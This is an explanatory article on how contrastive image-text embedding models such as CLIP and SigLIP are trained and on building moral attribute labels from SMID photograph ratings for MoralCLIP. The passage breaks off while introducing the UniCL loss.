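# Adding Attribute Labels to Image-Text Embedding Spaces, and Testing Whether Such Spaces Carry Morality

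## How images and text are trained into one space

An image-text embedding space is a vector space in which a computer can compare images directly with text. Neural networks called encoders turn each image or piece of text into a list of numbers (its embedding), and training adjusts the encoders until the embeddings of an image and its caption lie close together. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) made the method popular after OpenAI published it in 2021, and image search and text-to-image generators have since relied on such spaces.

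The captions come from the web and mostly describe what is in the picture, such as a dog, a beach or a man holding a stick. A person who looks at the same picture also judges it, for example as cruel, touching or badly lit. Researchers have asked whether a space trained on captions carries such judgements anyway, and some have used extra labels to train them in. Both lines of research depend on how the space is trained, and a reader can follow the arithmetic with a pocket calculator.

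### The encoders and the loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first trained a network to predict the words of each picture's caption, but it learned slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching each picture in a batch to its caption. Learning was four times as efficient with matching as with predicting words when both used the same simple text encoding.

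One encoder processes images and the other processes text. They share no weights, and each ends in a linear projection to the same number of dimensions. The program then normalises each vector by dividing it by its length, so all the vectors lie on a sphere of radius 1. The dot product of two such vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The loss depends on the encoders only through these cosine similarities.

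Write $x_i$ for the vector of picture $i$, $y_i$ for the vector of its caption, $N$ for the number of pairs in the batch and $\tau$ for a positive number called the temperature. CLIP minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns a list of scores into probabilities adding up to 1. For picture $i$, it gives the probability of that picture's caption among all the captions in the batch. The second fraction holds the caption fixed and runs over the pictures, which makes the loss symmetric. The loss is 0 for a correct match with probability 1, and 0.69 for one with probability 0.5. Losses that raise the similarity of matching pairs relative to the non-matching pairs in the same batch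 are called contrastive, and this one is also known as InfoNCE.

In a batch of three image-caption pairs, one picture might have a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 with the other two. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.07 gives 4.29, 2.86 and 1.43. Their exponentials are about 72.7, 17.4 and 4.2, which add up to about 94.2. The true caption therefore gets a probability of 72.7/94.2, or about 0.77, and the loss for this picture is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. The losses for the other two pictures and the three captions are computed in the same way, and the batch loss is the average of all six.

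Now let one of the wrong captions come nearly as close as the right one:

| Cosines (true caption, then the two wrong ones) | Probability and loss at temperature 0.07 | Probability and loss at temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.77, loss 0.26 | 0.99995, loss 0.00005 |
| 0.30, 0.29, 0.10 | 0.52, loss 0.65 | 0.73, loss 0.31 |
| 0.30, 0.31, 0.10 | 0.45, loss 0.79 | 0.27, loss 1.31 |

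Training pushes each wrong caption away in proportion to the probability it receives. Moving the second caption from 0.20 to 0.29 raises its share from 0.18 to 0.45, so training pushes it away about 2.4 times as hard. The third caption is already far enough away to have little effect. Lowering the temperature makes the probabilities more sensitive to differences in similarity. At 0.01, a correct caption that leads by 0.10 receives nearly all the probability, while one that trails by 0.01 produces a substantial loss. CLIP adjusts its temperature during training. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and set a minimum of 0.01, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports that it ends up at that minimum. The right-hand column is therefore closer to the finished model.

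Real batches are much larger. With 32,768 pairs, the size CLIP used, each step compares over a billion combinations, nearly all of them mismatches.

### Classifying pictures with a sentence

Once the encoders are trained, they can classify images using text. To sort pictures into dogs and cats, a user encodes "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", computes the cosine similarity between each picture's embedding and each sentence's embedding, and picks the class with the higher similarity. Each sentence is called a prompt, and the procedure is called zero-shot because it uses no labelled examples of the classes. It is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder.

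Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, matching ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. A class name alone can be ambiguous, as "crane" may mean a bird or a machine. Putting the name into the sentence frame raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the vectors of 80 different frames added another 3.5. The method did badly on counting objects, judging the distance to the nearest car and several other specialised or abstract tasks.

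### SigLIP: each pair on its own

The softmax makes every pair's loss depend on the rest of the batch. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced it with a separate yes-or-no decision for every combination of picture and caption. Their model is called SigLIP, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

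Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, $t$ corresponds to $1/\tau$, and $b$ is a learned offset. Zhai and colleagues start $t$ at 10 and $b$ at −10, so a pair with cosine 0.30 initially scores 10 × 0.30 − 10 = −7, which gives a match probability below one in a thousand. A low starting probability is sensible because each image in a batch of 32,768 has one true caption and 32,767 false ones. Without the offset, the false pairs would dominate the first steps of training.

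The sigmoid loss did clearly better than the softmax at batch sizes below about 16,000, and the difference shrank as batches grew. Both losses treat every other caption in the batch as unrelated to the picture, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues concede is "usually noisy and imperfect". If a batch contains two photographs of birthday cakes, both losses treat each photograph as a mismatch with the other's caption, even when that caption fits it well.

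### The gap between images and texts

Pictures and captions occupy separate regions of the sphere. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that images and texts lie on two separate ellipsoid shells, which a linear boundary can divide. This separation is usually called the modality gap, a modality being a kind of input.

The gap can persist partly because the softmax in the loss depends only on differences between cosines. Adding 0.50 to all three cosines in the worked row would make them 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 but leave the probabilities unchanged. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) shows that once each point's true partner is also its nearest neighbour across the gap, the loss and its gradient can come arbitrarily near zero with the gap still open. It also derives how training produces this result. Untrained encoders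 place pictures and texts in two tight, distant clusters. The first training steps flatten each cluster along the line that joins them, and after that the gradient aligns pairs in every direction except along that line.

Mager and colleagues attribute more of the gap to the loss. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on versions of the same handwritten digits, so there was no initial gap and both encoders saw the same kind of data. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of vectors separated immediately. Distant starting clusters therefore cannot be the whole cause, though an experiment on digits with a very small network does not show how much they contribute in CLIP.

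It is less clear whether the gap does harm. Chowers and colleagues shift one set of vectors towards the mean of the other and report that accuracy holds while the model becomes steadier under small disturbances. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) tests a similar shift on ten classification datasets and reports that, as the shift grows, the gap keeps shrinking but accuracy eventually falls. The two findings may be compatible. The guarantee of unchanged accuracy assumes that the gap is exactly at right angles to the differences within each set. Real models may meet that condition only roughly, in which case a large enough shift would start to reorder the neighbours.

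Because of the gap between text and image vectors, a boundary that separates kind from unkind sentences may not separate pictures correctly.

### Models in use in 2025 and 2026

CLIP is now an old model, but much of the research on attributes still uses it, and newer models still use its two-encoder design. SigLIP 2, which Google DeepMind published in February 2025, keeps SigLIP's architecture and sigmoid loss and adds other training objectives. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, attached a text decoder to the image encoder during training, trained it to write captions and locate the regions that captions mention, and left it out of the released model. For the last fifth of training, they added two objectives that involve no text. In one, the encoder receives a small crop of a picture and learns to match the representation of the whole picture. In the other, it learns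 to predict the features of masked patches. They also changed the training data to 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages, filtered to reduce biased associations with sensitive attributes. At the same model size and image resolution, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 68.3% for CLIP, 76.2% for SigLIP and 78.2% for SigLIP 2.

Mistral, a French AI company, released a new model of this type, Clipstral, on 30 November 2026. It has an image encoder, a text encoder and a small add-on for video, and was the strongest open model of up to 4 billion parameters at retrieving images and videos. The paper *Clipstral* (Csákány, 2026) also introduces a test of small details in full high-resolution photographs, on which every model compared scored within ten points of chance. This weakness matters for moral attributes because a small object in someone's hand can decide how people judge a scene.

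The other current approach starts from a multimodal language model, which accepts both pictures and text. *Reason to Contrast* (2026) describes a common method in which an instruction and the input pass through one shared network, and the internal state at the final token serves as the embedding. Google's Gemini Embedding 2, announced in March 2026 (Choi and Duerig, *Gemini Embedding 2*), averages over all the tokens instead. These models can turn a photograph and a question about it into one vector, whereas CLIP processes picture and text separately and compares them only through the final cosine.

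*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the contrastive loss after the change of architecture, with some modifications. Many training examples include a hard negative, a wrong answer chosen because it resembles the right one. The loss also leaves out a supposed mismatch when two examples in the batch share the same query or target. This matters most for classification tasks, where many items have the same label, and attribute labels raise the same problem. Training starts with a large, noisy set of pairs and then moves to a wider range of tasks. The final model averages the weights of several runs.

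Open models built this way include *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), from January, and *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026), from December. OpenEmbed combines contrastive learning with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another's outputs. Xie released its training data and code along with the weights, while most industry laboratories release no more than the weights. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small open model from Google that covers text, images, audio and video in one space.

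Comparing training methods across all these models can easily mislead. *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) first tuned four ordinary settings of a standard baseline, including the learning rate and the number of visual tokens, then compared contrastive strategies under equal conditions. Likewise, a model trained with added labels should be compared with one that had the same tuning but was trained without them.

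### What the objective rewards

Radford and colleagues describe each training step as a small classification task with 32,768 classes and one example of each. Any information that helps the model tell one caption from the others lowers the loss. Suppose a photograph shows a woman handing soup to a man on a pavement, and its caption describes this. If the rest of the batch is about motorbikes, kitchens and football, "soup" and "pavement" are enough to find the match. Recognising that the act is kind doesn't help here, but it would if the caption called the act kind, or if another caption in the batch also mentioned soup and a pavement but described the woman throwing the bowl.

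The space therefore represents an attribute only to the extent that captions mention it or things associated with it. Kindness is associated with soup kitchens, bandages and hugs, so an encoder that represents those well also represents some of kindness. But a model can score well on a moral test just by recognising soup kitchens, so these tests need to control for what the pictures show.

Word order is a well-studied parallel. A caption's words usually identify its picture in any order, and *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites evidence that a "bag-of-words" signal, which ignores order, can be enough to train strong zero-shot image models. Training does little to teach a model information it can minimise the loss without.

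This argument about incentives does not prove that information is missing from the finished vectors. Only testing them can show what they contain. A large encoder may preserve plenty that the loss never required. The newer recipes also weaken the link to captions. SigLIP 2's masked prediction rewards visual detail that no caption mentions, and an embedding model that starts from Gemini inherits whatever Gemini had already learned.

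### Attribute labels, and three ways to carry an attribute

An attribute label describes something other than the content of a picture or its caption, such as a moral, emotional or aesthetic judgement. For a photograph of a man shouting at a boy in a car park, the caption might name the man, the boy and the car park. Attribute labels might record that viewers find the act harmful, feel uneasy about the scene, or think the picture is badly composed. These labels are also called non-semantic, though the name is loose because moral judgements have meaning too and people often put them into words. The intended contrast is with description, but the two can overlap, since a caption like "heroic rescue" both describes and judges. Losses that use attribute labels change which pairs count as similar during training.

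To say that a space "carries" an attribute can mean three different things, and a collection of holiday photographs gives an example of each.

An attribute is *readable* if a probe can predict it from the embeddings. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains on embeddings without changing the encoder that produced them. For example, time of day is readable if a probe trained on a few hundred photograph embeddings labeled "morning" or "evening" can correctly sort the remaining photographs. Mager and colleagues use one probe to predict whether an embedding came from a picture or a text and another to predict what it depicts.

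An attribute is *organising* if it shapes distances, so that nearest neighbours tend to share it. Subject matter is usually organising, so the nearest neighbours of a beach photograph are other beach photographs, regardless of the time of day they were taken.

A probe can read time of day from an embedding by putting all its weight on one direction, even if time of day has little effect on which images are close together. A nearest-neighbour search weights all directions equally, and the squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared differences along those directions. If two beach photographs differ by 0.1 along the direction that marks time of day, and the squared distance between them is 0.5, then time of day accounts for 0.01 of that 0.5, or 2%.

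CLIP's loss helps only indirectly here, because it compares pictures with texts and never pictures with pictures. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that two captions equally similar to a picture need not be similar to each other. In the worked example, two captions that each have a cosine of 0.30 with the same picture could have any cosine from −0.82 to 1 with each other. The same holds for two pictures and one caption.

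An attribute of images is *reachable from text* if a written prompt, or a classifier trained only on sentences, can find it. For example, someone who types "birthday party" into a phone's photo search and gets the right pictures has reached that attribute without labelling any photographs. Any attribute that a prompt can find by cosine similarity is also readable, because the prompt's vector acts as a linear classifier on the image vectors.

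Text prompts often fail to detect an attribute that can be read from the image embeddings. Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot classifiers with linear probes on the same CLIP embeddings. On most datasets the prompts scored 10 to 25 points lower, and on only five did they come within 3 points. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that image and text embeddings each retain information about how words combine, but that comparisons between them lose it. As a remedy, it tests a single matrix that realigns the text vectors. Chowers and colleagues note that swapping one sentence frame for an equivalent one can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%, so a researcher who gets a poor result from one wording should try several before concluding that text prompts cannot detect the attribute.

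## Turning moral judgements of photographs into labels

Researchers need a label for each picture before they can train an attribute into an embedding space or test for it. For morality, the labels start with people's ratings. *MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) converted such ratings into categories like "harm" and "loyalty" and used them to train a version of CLIP. Human ratings supplied the labels for only 2,401 of its 15,000 images, and a classifier labelled the rest.

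### Moral Foundations Theory and its critics

The categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. It holds that people everywhere have a few kinds of quick moral intuition, and that cultures build different moralities on them. The original version has five, each with a good and a bad side:

| Foundation | Concern | Virtue and vice |
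|---|---|---|
| Care | physical and emotional suffering | care, harm |
| Fairness | justice, rights and exploitation | fairness, cheating |
| Loyalty | obligations to one's own group | loyalty, betrayal |
| Authority | deference to superiors | respect, subversion |
| Purity | bodily and spiritual contamination | sanctity, degradation |

Haidt has since helped to revise the list in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari et al., 2023), which used data from 25 populations to split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). If a photograph shows a foreman handing identical pay packets to a fast worker and a slow one, the pay is fair by the standard of equality and unfair by that of proportionality. If raters have only one fairness scale, those who favour equality and those who favour proportionality will both report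 that the picture makes them think about fairness, and the scale will not show that they mean different things.

The theory's original questionnaire has also worked poorly across countries. Atari and colleagues cite a study of 27 countries in which a short form of it did not measure the same things in every country, and work in Iran where the five-part structure did not hold. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019) reports that the structure did hold across 30 societies, but Atari and colleagues object that it grouped those societies only as Western or non-Western.

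Other critics reject the idea of separate foundations. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that moral judgement always rests on perceived harm, meaning one mind intentionally damaging another. Gray and Pratt (2024), in their review *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, likewise maintain that cultures differ because they see harm in different places. The twelve studies in *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* trace political disputes to disagreement about who is vulnerable. Purity has drawn the most criticism. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* analyses how papers published from 1990 to 2019 defined the term, and concludes that it covers a mixture of ideas with little in common except that none of them is obvious harm between people.

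Defenders answer that the critics stretch the word "harm". *Volkswagen moral psychology*, a reply published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, argues that the critics count institutional and spiritual offences as harm, then compare this broad idea with a caricature of the five foundations as sealed mental modules. There is also experimental evidence for a difference in kind. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people judge violence and maltreatment more harshly as their frequency and magnitude increase, but that these factors matter much less for sacrilege or deviant sexual acts. A single harm-based mechanism would not obviously produce that difference. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* calls the evidence for exactly five or six foundations mixed, but finds support for distinguishing harm, fairness and loyalty.

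The categories can therefore describe what a picture brings to mind, even if they are not five separate parts of the mind. However, the five labels may not carry five independent pieces of information.

### The photographs and the raters

The human ratings come from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), a set of 2,941 photographs compiled by Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018). To keep their own ideas about morality from shaping the collection, the researchers asked 476 online workers, about 90% of them in the United States and the rest in India, to find 20 pictures each on Flickr or Wikimedia Commons. Each worker searched for two moral concepts assigned at random from a list that included treachery, teamwork, tradition and cruelty in the animal kingdom. The researchers added 362 pictures of their own and kept only those with permissive licences. A second group of 285 workers then screened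 out famous people, prominent text, logos and anything that was not a photograph.

Some concepts are harder to photograph than others, so SMID has fewer distinctive pictures of unfairness, disloyalty and disrespect than of harm and degradation. A single photograph can show an assault, but to recognize infidelity, which Crone and colleagues give as a typical betrayal, the viewer has to know that someone is sleeping with a person other than their spouse.

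The raters were 1,812 online workers in the United States and 904 psychology undergraduates in Melbourne, although Condez and colleagues call SMID "expert annotated". Each person rated 30 to 40 pictures from 1 to 5 on eight scales. One scale measured moral valence, from "immoral/blameworthy" to "moral/praiseworthy". Another measured pleasantness, and a third measured how calming or exciting the picture was. The other five measured how much the picture made the rater think about each moral foundation, from "not at all" to "very much".

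These scales measure only relevance, so a rescue and a beating can both score 5 on care, which raters judge as the single concept "care/harm". The moral valence scale is the only one that records whether the rater approved.

Each picture received about 35 ratings per scale. Crone and colleagues made sure that at least five came from each of four groups: American workers who called themselves liberal, those who called themselves conservative, those who called themselves moderate or other, and the Australian students.

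Individual raters often disagreed. Crone and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the pictures rather than from differences between raters or chance. For a single rating, it was between 0.40 and 0.60 for moral valence and pleasantness and below 0.40 for all five foundations, with care the highest and fairness the lowest. For ratings averaged across people, it was above 0.75 on all eight scales. If one rating has reliability $r$, a standard formula gives the average of $k$ ratings a reliability of $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. Even if $r$ is only 0.2, an average of 30 ratings reaches 6/6.8, or 0.88. A new group of similar raters would therefore produce nearly the same averages, though people within each group might still disagree.

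The scales also overlap. In the SMID data, average moral valence correlates with average pleasantness at 0.87, so pleasantness alone accounts for about 76% of the variance in moral valence. A label built on moral valence may therefore partly record unpleasant content instead of wrongdoing. *The Dutch moral foundations stimulus database* (Hopp, Jargow and colleagues, 2024) cites the 0.87 correlation as the reason for dropping the pleasantness scale when selecting pictures.

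The relevance scores for every pair of foundations correlate above 0.5. Crone and colleagues caution that this does not make the foundations the same thing, since height and weight correlate about as strongly. Averaging also exaggerates the overlap. Care and fairness correlate at 0.58 across pictures when ratings are averaged, but at 0.32 within the typical rater, and for 11% of raters the correlation is negative.

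### From two averages to one label

Condez and colleagues combine two averages, moral valence and relevance, to label a picture on each foundation:

- *vice* if moral valence is below 2.5 and relevance is above 2.84
- *virtue* if moral valence is above 3.5 and relevance is above 2.84
- *neither* if moral valence is in the middle range and relevance is below 2.15

Pictures outside these regions get no label on that foundation. Crone and colleagues had already used cut-offs of 2.5 and 3.5 to separate bad, neutral and good pictures, while Condez and colleagues set the relevance cut-offs at percentiles of the ratings.

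A photograph might show two men in one football club's scarves kicking a supporter of another club, who is lying on the ground. If its average moral valence is 1.8, any label it gets must be a vice.

| Foundation | Average relevance | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.3 | harm |
| Fairness | 2.9 | cheating |
| Loyalty | 3.2 | betrayal |
| Authority | 2.6 | none (between the cut-offs) |
| Purity | 2.3 | none (between the cut-offs) |

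The label "betrayal" means only that raters thought the scene was bad and that it made them think about loyalty. Nobody in this picture betrays anyone, and if anything, the attackers are too loyal to their club. Condez and colleagues acknowledge that matching good pictures with virtues and bad ones with vices is a simplification.

A picture also cannot be labelled good on one foundation and bad on another, because the same moral rating sets the direction for all five. A soldier who beats a prisoner to avenge a comrade might be loyal and cruel, and an employee who exposes a fraud might be fair and disloyal, but the rule cannot record either combination. Five labels with three values each allow 243 combinations, but the rule can produce only 63, even if the gaps count as "neither": one with no moral content, 31 of virtues and 31 of vices.

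Condez and colleagues kept the 2,401 of 2,941 pictures that had a clear result on at least one foundation. They do not specify what label a picture receives in training for foundations without a clear result, although their classifier's loss includes a term for every foundation.

The cut-offs keep opposite labels apart. A picture's average would have to move by more than one point to turn a vice into a virtue, and for most pictures the 95% confidence interval is less than one point wide. The cut-offs are less reliable in deciding whether a picture gets a moral label at all. With 35 raters, if four people each answered one point higher, the average could rise from 2.45 to 2.56, and the picture would lose all its vice labels.

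### Labelling more pictures with a classifier

SMID is small for contrastive training, so Condez and colleagues used it to train a classifier, the Visual Moral Compass, which then labelled more pictures. The classifier consists of CLIP's image encoder and five small classifiers, one per moral foundation, each of which assigns probabilities to virtue, vice and neither. Training changed only the encoder's last layer and the five small classifiers. Condez and colleagues trained on 80% of the labelled SMID pictures, chose settings using 10% and ran the final test on the other 10%.

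On the test pictures, the classifier reached an average F1 score of 0.796. F1 combines precision (the share of pictures given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of pictures deserving a label that get it), and a perfect score is 1. Care scored highest at 0.844, followed by authority at 0.811, and fairness scored lowest at 0.712. These scores measure how well the classifier reproduces the labelling rule on pictures from the same collection, after the rule has removed many of the borderline cases, but not whether the rule matches what people mean by betrayal or subversion.

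Condez and colleagues then ran the classifier on the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, and on 10 million images from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. They kept 10,602 ImageNet pictures with moral labels. Moral content in LAION was rare and usually mild, so from that collection they kept 1,997 pictures that the classifier labelled neutral on every foundation. The classifier therefore supplied 12,599 of the 15,000 labels, or 84%.

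Labelling pictures with a classifier can introduce errors that a larger sample will not average out. The classifier starts from CLIP's image encoder, so if CLIP confuses two kinds of scene, the labels may repeat the confusion, and a new CLIP model trained on them will then learn it as moral information. A model could also do well on part of the set by learning what LAION pictures generally look like, since every LAION picture is neutral and the ImageNet pictures were included because the classifier labelled them morally relevant.

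The pictures also needed captions. Many captioning models refuse to describe disturbing scenes or tone them down, so Condez and colleagues used MoonDream2B, which does neither, to write ten captions for each SMID and ImageNet picture and five for each LAION picture. They gave each caption the label of its picture. If the model described the football attack as "three men on a street at night", that sentence would enter the training set labelled harm, cheating and betrayal. Condez and colleagues acknowledge that a picture's label may not fit its caption, and suggest having people label the captions directly.

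### Checking the labels against people

To check the machine labels, Condez and colleagues had twelve university students label 200 pictures from the set, with three students labelling each batch of 50. The students chose virtue, neutral or vice for each foundation and were told to answer quickly. The researchers excluded one student, whose answers hardly varied, from the analysis.

Two statistics summarise the results, and both correct for agreement that would happen by chance. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the students. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same answers were shuffled at random, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Cohen's kappa compares the classifier with the students' majority answer:

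$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Suppose both sides call 80% of pictures neutral, 10% virtuous and 10% vicious. They would agree on 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 66%, of pictures even if their answers had no connection. An observed agreement of 70% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.04/0.34, or about 0.12.

| Foundation | Agreement among students (alpha) | Classifier against majority (kappa) | Pictures with a consensus |
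|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.417 | 0.451 | 85.1% |
| Fairness | 0.184 | 0.233 | 94.6% |
| Loyalty | 0.293 | 0.338 | 88.4% |
| Authority | 0.217 | 0.024 | 83.7% |
| Purity | 0.397 | 0.216 | 93.8% |

Condez and colleagues conclude that these results "validate that our classifier captures genuine moral patterns" suitable for training. The evidence for this is reasonable for care, where the classifier agrees moderately well with the majority. The authority result counts against it, because a kappa of 0.024, with a stated uncertainty of ±0.091, is indistinguishable from chance.

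The classifier matched the students' majority much better on fairness than on authority, even though the students agreed slightly more about authority, so disagreement among them does not fully explain the authority result. The classifier did learn its task, since authority had the second-highest F1 score. The rule may be the problem, because the students decided whether a picture showed respect or subversion, while the rule depends on whether it is bad and brings authority to mind. Or a classifier trained on SMID may work less well on ImageNet. Asking the same students to label SMID pictures would help separate these explanations, because their answers could then be compared with the rule without using the classifier.

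The high consensus figures add little support. If consensus means a majority, as the use of majority votes suggests, three people choosing among three options fail to reach it only when all three answers differ. Three people choosing uniformly at random would reach a majority 78% of the time. If each independently picked neutral 80% of the time and the other two options 10% each, they would reach one 95% of the time. Frequent neutral answers would also explain why fairness has the highest consensus but the lowest alpha.

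Condez and colleagues note that their alphas are similar to those for well-known collections of tweets and Reddit posts with moral labels. This suggests that the task is hard for people in general, but it does not make the labels more reliable. All five alphas are well below 0.667, the lowest value Klaus Krippendorff recommended even for tentative conclusions.

### What averaging hides

A picture that every rater scores 3 for moral valence has the same average as one that half of them score 1 and the other half 5, so the average doesn't distinguish indifference from disagreement. Under the labelling rule, the second picture probably gets no label, because people who react so strongly are likely to find it relevant, and a relevant picture with a middling average falls outside all three regions. The rule therefore tends to remove pictures that people disagree about.

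Crone and colleagues distinguish three reasons why ratings of a picture may vary widely. The picture may be ambiguous, so that some viewers see a play-fight and others an assault. A single viewer may feel both approval and disapproval. Viewers may also agree about what is happening but disagree about whether it is wrong. Averaging the ratings treats variation from all three sources as noise.

Some of the disagreement follows politics. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), which covers work by Atari and colleagues, reports that conservatives scored higher on loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality, while liberals scored higher on care and equality. SMID's balance of liberals and conservatives prevents either side from dominating the average, but some averages are compromises that few raters on either side would accept.

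Moral judgements also vary by culture, and SMID's raters all came from the United States or Australia. Purity and loyalty receive the least support in Western nations and matter considerably more in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco, according to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*. The only direct comparison of SMID ratings covered here is with the Netherlands, which is culturally much closer to the original raters' countries. Hopp and colleagues showed Dutch adults 120 SMID pictures, most of them chosen as strong examples of a single foundation. The Dutch raters broadly agreed with the original raters about which pictures were good and bad. Of the care pictures, 95% again scored highest on care, but only 35% of the purity pictures scored highest on purity. Many of the purity pictures showed prostitution or recreational drug use,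 which Dutch people tend to tolerate. Hopp and colleagues point out that part of the drop is statistical, because pictures chosen for extreme scores usually score less extremely the second time. However, the same effect applies to the care pictures, and nearly all of those still scored highest on care.

Condez and colleagues recognise that averaging "erases variation in moral interpretation" and say that preserving that variation would require several, possibly conflicting, labels for the same picture. The data for some alternatives to averaging already exist.

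The simplest approach is to skip the categories and predict the average ratings directly, as *Visual moral inference and communication* (Zhu, Ramezani and Xu, 2025) does with SMID. This removes the arbitrary cut-offs, so pictures rated 2.45 and 2.55 get nearly the same label, but the average still hides disagreement among raters.

A second option is to keep the distribution of ratings. SMID's published data give the proportion of raters who placed each picture on the good side, the bad side or the midpoint of the moral scale, along with the standard deviation of every rating. A classifier can learn from those proportions instead of a single category. If raters split evenly between bad and good, its loss is lowest when it predicts 50% for each, so its prediction reflects the disagreement. Psychologists already use the spread of ratings. For example, the Japanese experiment in *Predictive cues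 elicit a liminal confirmation bias in the moral evaluation* selected SMID pictures by both the average and the standard deviation to compare contested pictures with uncontested ones.

A third option is to give each picture one label per group of raters, for example one from liberals and one from conservatives. This separates disagreement between groups from confusion about the picture, but SMID guarantees only five raters from each political group. If their answers have a standard deviation of one point, an average of five is uncertain by at least 0.9 points either way, compared with about 0.3 for an average of 35. A model can learn a group's general tendencies from thousands of these noisy averages, but the label on any one picture would be unreliable without more raters.

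Even with these changes, a loyal thug could still be labelled a traitor. To prevent this, raters have to judge virtue and vice separately for each foundation, as the twelve students did for 200 pictures. If SMID's raters were asked to do the same, a picture could be labelled both loyal and harmful.

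## Ways to add attribute labels to the contrastive loss

Once the pictures have labels, a researcher can add the labels to the captions, use them to choose which pairs count as matches, or use them in an extra term of the loss. Training can change the whole model or only a small part of it. These choices affect whether the attribute becomes readable, organising or reachable from text, and how much of the pictures' content the space still represents.

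A batch of four image-caption pairs makes the differences concrete:

| Pair | Picture and caption | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | A nurse bandages a child's knee | care |
| B | A footballer carries an injured teammate | care, loyalty |
| C | A man kicks a dog | harm |
| D | A bicycle leans against a wall | none |

### Writing the label into the caption

The simplest method keeps CLIP's loss and adds the label to the caption, so caption A becomes "care, a nurse bandages a child's knee". The text encoder processes the label, so a user may later find such pictures by typing it. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) scores app screens by their cosine similarity with a description that includes a label, such as "ui screenshot, well-designed, settings page of an e-reader".

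The most common failure is that the model barely learns the added word, because it can already match the pictures with their captions using the words "nurse", "footballer", "dog" and "bicycle".

Models of human preference solve this problem by comparing two pictures that have the same text. If $x_1$ is the picture a person preferred, $x_2$ the other one and $y$ the text they share, a typical loss is

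$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{x_1\cdot y/\tau}}{e^{x_1\cdot y/\tau}+e^{x_2\cdot y/\tau}}$$

Matching the subject of the text no longer distinguishes the two pictures, because both were made for that text. PickScore and HPSv2 are CLIP-based models that learned from human choices. According to *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), PickScore used over 500,000 generated images and HPSv2 used 798,000 preferences on 433,000 pairs. The newer HPSv3 learned from 1.5 million pairs and starts from a multimodal language model instead of CLIP. PickScore and HPSv2 remain in use, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) evaluates generated images with both.

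Peng and colleagues collected 12,000 comparisons of app screens from 20 professional designers. Their loss also accounts for whether a designer called one screen "better" or "much better". The designers often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, within the range the twelve students reached on moral labels. A model fine-tuned on 360 comparisons by one designer predicted that designer's choices better than a model fine-tuned on 7,200 comparisons by all of them. When people dispute labels, a small amount of data from the person whose choices are being predicted may therefore help more than a larger amount from many people.

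### Letting the label decide which pairs match

Plain CLIP treats caption B as a wrong answer for picture A, although both show care. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same problem in a model trained only on images by counting all pictures of the same class as matches, or positives. *Unified Contrastive Learning in Image-Text-Label Space* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to images and text in a method called UniCL.

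Write $c_i$ for the label of pair $i$, and $P(i)$ for its set of positives, meaning all pairs $k$ in the batch with $c_k = c_i$. In the notation used for CLIP, UniCL's loss is

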